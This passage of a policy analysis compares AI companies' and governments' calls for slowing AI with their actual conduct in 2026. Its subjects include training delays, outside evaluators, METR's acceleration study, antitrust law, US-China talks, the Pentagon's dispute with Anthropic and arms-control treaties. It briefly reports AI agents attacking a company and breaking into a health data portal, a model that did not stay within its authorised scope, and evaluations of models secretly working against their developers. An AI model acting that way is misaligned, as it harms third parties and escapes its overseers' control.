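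OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

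| Statement | Asked of others | Bound the speaker immediately | Waited on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Government support for tools to pace AI | Nothing | The tools and any slowdown |
| Amodei, 12 September | Evaluators at every frontier developer; common standards; international talks | Evaluators at Anthropic | Limits on the rate of progress |
| Altman, September | Similar safety work at other developers; a federal framework | Evaluators at OpenAI; safety cases, already in use | International coordination |
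| Amodei, 30 November | A law with five parts | A delay in training, a 14-day wait and a hold on some releases | The longer wait; a regulator's power to block models |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | A promise never to surrender human control; shared thresholds | The same promise; publication of perplexity figures | The thresholds and limits |

Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi points out that this objection seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everyone. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for when that point has come.

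### What the companies did after September

Both companies continued to release models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, compares Anthropic's releases and share offering with Amodei's essays. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weaker source, gives the dates for Google. The table lists these events with the other main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Words | Conduct |
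|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 September | Amodei calls for slower progress; Altman agrees | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces its agreement with METR | Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's systems |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
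| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed a training run | Anthropic files publicly for its share offering |
| 4 November | Altman says human control should constrain AI progress | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 16 November | | OpenAI signs agreements with four groups of assessors |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading after an $81 billion offering |
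| 30 November | Amodei asks for a legal speed limit; Altman and Brockman ask for limits on superintelligence | Anthropic confirms that training will start in January and announces its 14-day rule |

The releases were in tension with the speeches, as the Washington Post noted in a report cited by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. They don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because Amodei had asked for slower improvement in capabilities, and a company can release a finished model while working more slowly on the next one. But releases increase the pressure on rivals and bring in money for more training.

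Google visibly did the least to slow down. It released four frontier models in about five weeks after its AI laboratory backed the call. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. But the developers had never agreed on a pace or a date, so there was no shared understanding for Google to break.

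### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident or safety problem had prompted the decision. He said he would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

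A training delay sets a developer back more when the competition is close. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be almost half of its lead. The setback is smaller if other work can fill the time, and Anthropic's small-scale research continued.

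Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, so investors did not seem worried. But a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, and funds that track the index had to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't show that the delay did the company no harm.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay before 30 November. Its prospectus of 26 October mentioned that the company had "recently" decided to put off training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership on safety. But the earlier disclosure also shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay.

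Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The critic who made this complaint still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the delay more credible than one in an ordinary announcement, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway. METR's staff inside Anthropic could answer much of this criticism if they were free to examine the schedule and publish what they found.

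Amodei answers doubts about Anthropic's sincerity by saying that it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead. His clearest example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the model was ready in February, but they could see that it existed by April, when selected partners began using a preview. The last two months of that delay are therefore better documented than any part of the November delay.

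Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders can at least see whether a new model appears, but they don't know which models Anthropic would otherwise have released or when.

### The 14-day rule

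The 14-day wait applies to each new model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for safety, alignment and security work.

The direct loss from making researchers wait to use a new model is probably small. If a developer finishes a model every six weeks, and each one speeds up research by 10% compared with the one before, researchers who could use the new model immediately would do as much in six weeks as they would have done in 6.6 weeks at the old speed. With a two-week wait, they would do 6.4 weeks' worth, or 3% less.

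The wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would have a much larger effect. If a 75-day wait applied to every model in this example, researchers would usually be working with a model two generations old. But the wait would apply only to large increases in capability, so its effect would depend on how a regulator defined a large increase.

The 14-day rule is experimental, so Anthropic can drop it. Outsiders can't check it without records of how staff used the model, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not promise to publish any. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, which is hard to judge when making a model more reliable also makes it more useful. The trial could still be valuable if Anthropic reported how often staff asked for exceptions and how much work they had to postpone.

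### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August, Axios reported that month. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but gives no figure. Brockman said a quarter of production engineering work also stopped while engineers made OpenAI's systems more secure, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

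OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked another company, so it was pausing partly to fix its own problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Any company in that position might have paused to limit its legal and commercial losses. Even so, OpenAI stopped work on its best models while rivals continued, which a company determined to race at all costs would not have done. Outsiders largely have to take OpenAI's word for how much training it stopped.

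In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI changed an existing plan, and customers could see that no release followed. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep it back.

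### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic gave METR the broadest access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

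Other evaluators have less freedom at Anthropic. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower access than Altman promised. It signed agreements with four groups on 16 November:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
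- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, but if an employee who has not been pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

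Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The known terms support him, since OpenAI has so far delivered only part of what Altman offered. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep its promise by widening access.

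Anthropic came much closer to its own promise, though even METR is not allowed to examine model architecture, which many researchers at the company can do. Both companies also choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator that wants to be invited back a reason to soften its criticism. METR reduces this problem by refusing payment, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company.

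### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

METR had already begun a separate study at Anthropic when Amodei published his first essay. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR combined scores from many benchmarks using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast the combined score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according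 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of this number. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR gave little weight to employees' own estimates that the latest model made them around 12 times as productive, because these were quick answers to informal polls and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

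The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding them addresses a real safety concern, but it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

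METR's data come mostly from before Amodei's essay, and the acceleration was one of his reasons for writing it, so the finding doesn't show that he ignored his own advice. Anthropic did complete another training run in September or October, but he had said that pacing did not mean halting training. Still, the six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration. A developer moving at twice its old pace could stop work completely for six weeks and still make almost 1.8 years of normal progress in a year.

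Someone watching only public releases could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from a jump with Mythos. Including unreleased models made the acceleration clear. A company could therefore appear to slow down by releasing less while speeding up in private, so outsiders need internal data to check whether it has kept a promise to slow down.

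### Does competition law prevent a shared slowdown?

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. They can both be right, because the law treats an agreement between rivals differently from a decision one company makes alone.

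The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal between competitors to limit their output is a classic example, and a promise by three developers not to train a stronger model before an agreed date could look like one. Good intentions may not make such a promise legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to low bids and unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. EU law has a similar prohibition but exempts some agreements that benefit consumers.

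None of this stops a company from slowing down by itself. Anthropic postponed pretraining and OpenAI paused training without a deal with anyone. Companies may also campaign together for a law that slows them all. Shared safety standards carry more legal risk than either of these, but courts generally judge them by their effects and tolerate them more than limits on output. A standard for testing models is therefore legally safer than a limit on how fast companies may improve them.

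Competition law gives developers good reason to be cautious about agreeing with each other to limit how fast they develop AI, at least until a court or regulator clarifies what they may do. It doesn't excuse a developer that could slow down alone or give evaluators access but chooses not to. If Congress imposed Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

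## Governments that ask for restraint and refuse it

A slowdown ordered by Congress would bind every American developer, but not developers in China. The US and Chinese governments each regulate companies they also hope will beat the other country's. They therefore have the same reasons as a company to want a rival to hold back, and the same test for a double standard applies to them.

### What the United States asks and accepts

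The United States mainly uses export controls, rather than requests, to restrain China's AI development. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

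Export controls slow Chinese developers down, but they aren't a safety rule. A Chinese company can't earn a licence by testing its models well, while an American company can buy as many chips as it can afford even if its testing is poor. The controls are therefore weak evidence of whether the US government would accept restraint itself.

The Trump administration has also been willing to sell exceptions. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The fee does not reduce any danger the chips pose. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a commercial and strategic argument rather than a safety one.

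Washington also wants Chinese developers to stop training on the outputs of American models. In a White House memo on the subject, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The United States has been reluctant to sign even weak international statements. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while Britain complained that the declaration was too vague about global governance and national security. The declaration did not oblige anyone to test or delay a model, so China gave up very little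 by signing it.

Trump has consistently opposed a slowdown. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His position may be reckless, but it isn't a double standard about the pace of development, because he wasn't asking China to slow down.

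Trump took a similar approach at home with the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but any of the companies could abandon it without breaking the law, so a Chinese official could not treat it as an American promise of restraint.

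### What China asks and accepts

In its proposals, China mostly asks other countries to stop restricting it. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for human control of AI and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive blocs that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai. China would gain from most of these ideas because it is the main target of the American controls. Human control is the exception, since it could constrain China as much as anyone. Xi raised it again in Washington, saying AI's development should always remain "under human control".

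China calls for AI regulation abroad and also regulates AI services at home, more tightly than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

But the 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The rules mainly govern what a chatbot may tell people, and set no limit on how quickly a laboratory may train a stronger model. A framework that Chinese regulators backed in September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but it is only guidance.

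Meanwhile the Chinese government pays for faster development. In May 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the country's chip industry. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These targets concern the use of AI more than the power of the best models, but they give officials a reason to dislike anything that causes delay.

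In September 2026, Chinese state media dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a bid for dominance. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong called them an attempt to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper noted that news of Anthropic's planned share offering came out the day before Amodei's essay. It also listed Anthropic's purchases of computing power, including a $45 billion agreement with the data centre company Nscale. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, warned more generally against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

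The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls and put China under similar limits on the pace of progress, which would have made China slow down while it was behind. But if American companies slowed down alone, Chinese developers would have time to catch up, which would work against American dominance. Global Times also published its article before OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in late September and before Anthropic disclosed its training delay.

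The newspaper argued that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act on that belief, and the same argument applies to Xi's call for human control. None of the Chinese measures described here would hold back a powerful model on the grounds that its developer could not show that people would stay in control of it.

### When the excuse comes from the other side

Export controls are the best evidence of whether each government would accept its own excuse from its rival. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. It would decide case by case on exports used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. China cited national security, as America had for its own export controls in 2022.

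Trump called the move hostile and threatened an extra tariff of 100%. China had spent three years condemning American controls as an abuse of national security. Its new rule copied one of their most disputed features by regulating trade between other countries. Both governments suspended their newest measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month.

Each side can point to a difference between its controls and the other's. China acted shortly after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, so it could claim to be retaliating. The United States could reply that rare earths go into far more civilian goods than AI chips do. These differences might justify narrower or broader controls, but both governments still apply a double standard when they treat national security as a good reason for their own controls and a pretext for the other's.

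| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks of the other | To do without the most advanced chips; to stop copying American models | To lift export controls; to keep AI open to all countries and under human control |
| What it accepts for itself | Voluntary pledges by its companies; talks on risk | Binding rules for public AI services; talks on risk |
| What it exempts | The pace of development; military use | Development that doesn't serve the public; military use |
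| Which of its own excuses it rejects | National security, when China restricted rare earths | National security, when the United States restricted chips |

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in September. After the first summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to buy time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. China therefore had a reason to welcome talks about AI whether or not it worried about safety.

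The second summit produced two modest agreements on AI, to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments' announcements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ only in names and slightly in timing. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents.

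Neither announcement defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or calls for either country to slow down. A government could break these commitments only by refusing to talk or failing to set up the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

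The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If an agent did the same in China, officials there might mistake the accident for an American attack. A quick warning from Washington would be useful even if both countries were racing as fast as they could.

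Experts disagree about what would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a break-in like the Australian one did no damage, the United States would still have to report it under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

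Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a rule but the federal government does not, so Washington could promise to warn China about incidents that no federal law requires companies to report.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. He expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The United States would be offering advice on testing that its own federal law leaves voluntary.

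Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model of two states predicts the same difficulty.

### What states exempt for their armed forces

Governments that regulate AI usually exempt their own military and intelligence agencies. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. The EU had a legal reason, since its treaties leave national security to the member states.

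The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same surveillance system to an army and a police force, the police version has to comply with the Act, but a system used only by the army is exempt, however dangerous it is. Armed forces still have to obey the laws of war and answer to their governments. But a civilian developer could not escape the Act by promising to obey other laws, so states are holding companies to a rule they do not accept for themselves.

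The largest military powers have also resisted new international limits. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution encouraging progress towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human input. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, and China abstained. The resolution was not binding, and the United States had voted for a similar one in 2023. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

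China supports a ban on autonomous weapons in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In 2018 it proposed treating an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, it cannot be stopped once launched and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up much. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which lets the Defense Department decide what is appropriate.

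The United States and China have accepted one limit in common. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government would gain much from breaking this rule, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The agreement includes no inspections, so each has to take the other's word.

Military exemptions would weaken any agreement to slow AI development. If the United States and China limited the training of commercial models but exempted defence, either could move its most ambitious project to a military laboratory. The other would know this and might refuse to slow its own companies.

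### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also punish a company for restraint. The clearest example began as a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

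American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told the company to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

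On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

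Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

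OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the ban. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that other protections make up for this. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, under safety systems that the company operates. OpenAI says this setup lets it check that nobody uses the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

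Critics doubted these protections. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof. A contract that allows all lawful purposes offers little protection against new kinds of legal surveillance unless its other clauses forbid them. Although OpenAI could profit from the designation, it told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

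Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it under two laws. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon in September. The table draws on the California order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
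| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate against Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term |
| Result | The designation and the wider boycott were unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its work |

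The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or shut the model down, and its restrictions on use were only written terms. The appeals court focused instead on training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that they did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

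Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

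The government has a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces operate. But the Pentagon could have acted on this argument by choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do. Hegseth went much further by banning unrelated business with military contractors.

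The rulings differ on the government's motive, but even the appeals court's ruling in the government's favour supports the view that the government penalised restraint. The court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company would not drop its two restrictions. Those restrictions limited how customers use AI, though, not how fast Anthropic develops it.

The penalty did not cripple Anthropic. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the judges noted that its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. A smaller company that relied on defence contracts might not have survived. In terms of the games described earlier, the government lowered S, the payoff for showing restraint while a rival does not. It gave the rival a contract at about the same time.

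The administration objected when a company set limits on the government, but it does not oppose every limit on AI. In June, it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models.

### An unequal treaty that lasted

Double standards don't always destroy agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, even though it divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and could keep them. Every other member promises never to acquire any, and only these members have to accept full inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

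Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty isn't the only reason, since some countries never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection, but its unequal rules have clearly not made it fail.

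In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, countries got several things from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It bound their neighbours too, gave them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and committed the five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspections also gave them a reason to believe that their neighbours were complying. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track nuclear material closely enough to look for the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the agency considers sufficient for a bomb.

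The system has had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and its discovery led the agency to seek stronger powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Many members resent how little the nuclear powers have done to disarm, and in 2017 a large group of countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone.

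### An equal treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, holds every member to the same promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. President Nixon had already renounced them for the United States in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

The Soviet Union signed the convention, helped administer it, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The truth came out gradually after a leading scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

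The convention provides no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too, and without inspections Washington had no good way to prove that it wasn't. Neither the convention's equal rules nor America's unilateral restraint stopped the Soviet Union from cheating.

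### What the treaties suggest about AI

These cases show that an agreement can survive unequal rules, and that equal rules are not enough to make a determined government comply. They don't show that inspections alone explain the different outcomes, because the nuclear treaty also offered side benefits and had the support of both superpowers, and a bomb programme is harder to hide than a biological laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention has also lasted, in that it is still in force and nearly every country belongs to it.

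The nuclear treaty is a poor model for asking China to stay behind the United States, because it allowed every country that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them. China's models are only months behind the best American ones, which makes it more like a nuclear power in 1968 than a country without a bomb. The treaty is a better precedent for the two countries jointly asking everyone else to accept limits, though they would have to offer something valuable in return, such as access to chips or to safe models.

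AI would be harder for inspectors to monitor than nuclear weapons but easier than biological weapons. Like nuclear material, advanced chips come from only a few facilities, and the largest training runs need big data centres that use a lot of electricity. But a thief can copy a model's weights in hours, which is impossible with plutonium, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Inspectors who found a data centre would also have to work out what it was training, much as they would have to distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

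Countries tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and American biodefence work. Both governments could raise the same objections to inspections of AI, since the most advanced models are valuable trade secrets and both want to use them for defence.

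## How one-sided restraint reduces trust, and what can restore it

A party's restraint encourages its rival to hold back only if the rival believes in it. Some Soviet officials apparently did not believe that America had renounced biological weapons. AI developers and governments mostly know each other's plans from public statements, and in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that some statements of this kind provide no evidence of what the speaker plans to do.

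### Aumann's argument

Suppose two developers are in the assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Before they choose, one announces that it will hold back. The announcement is *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is free to break it.

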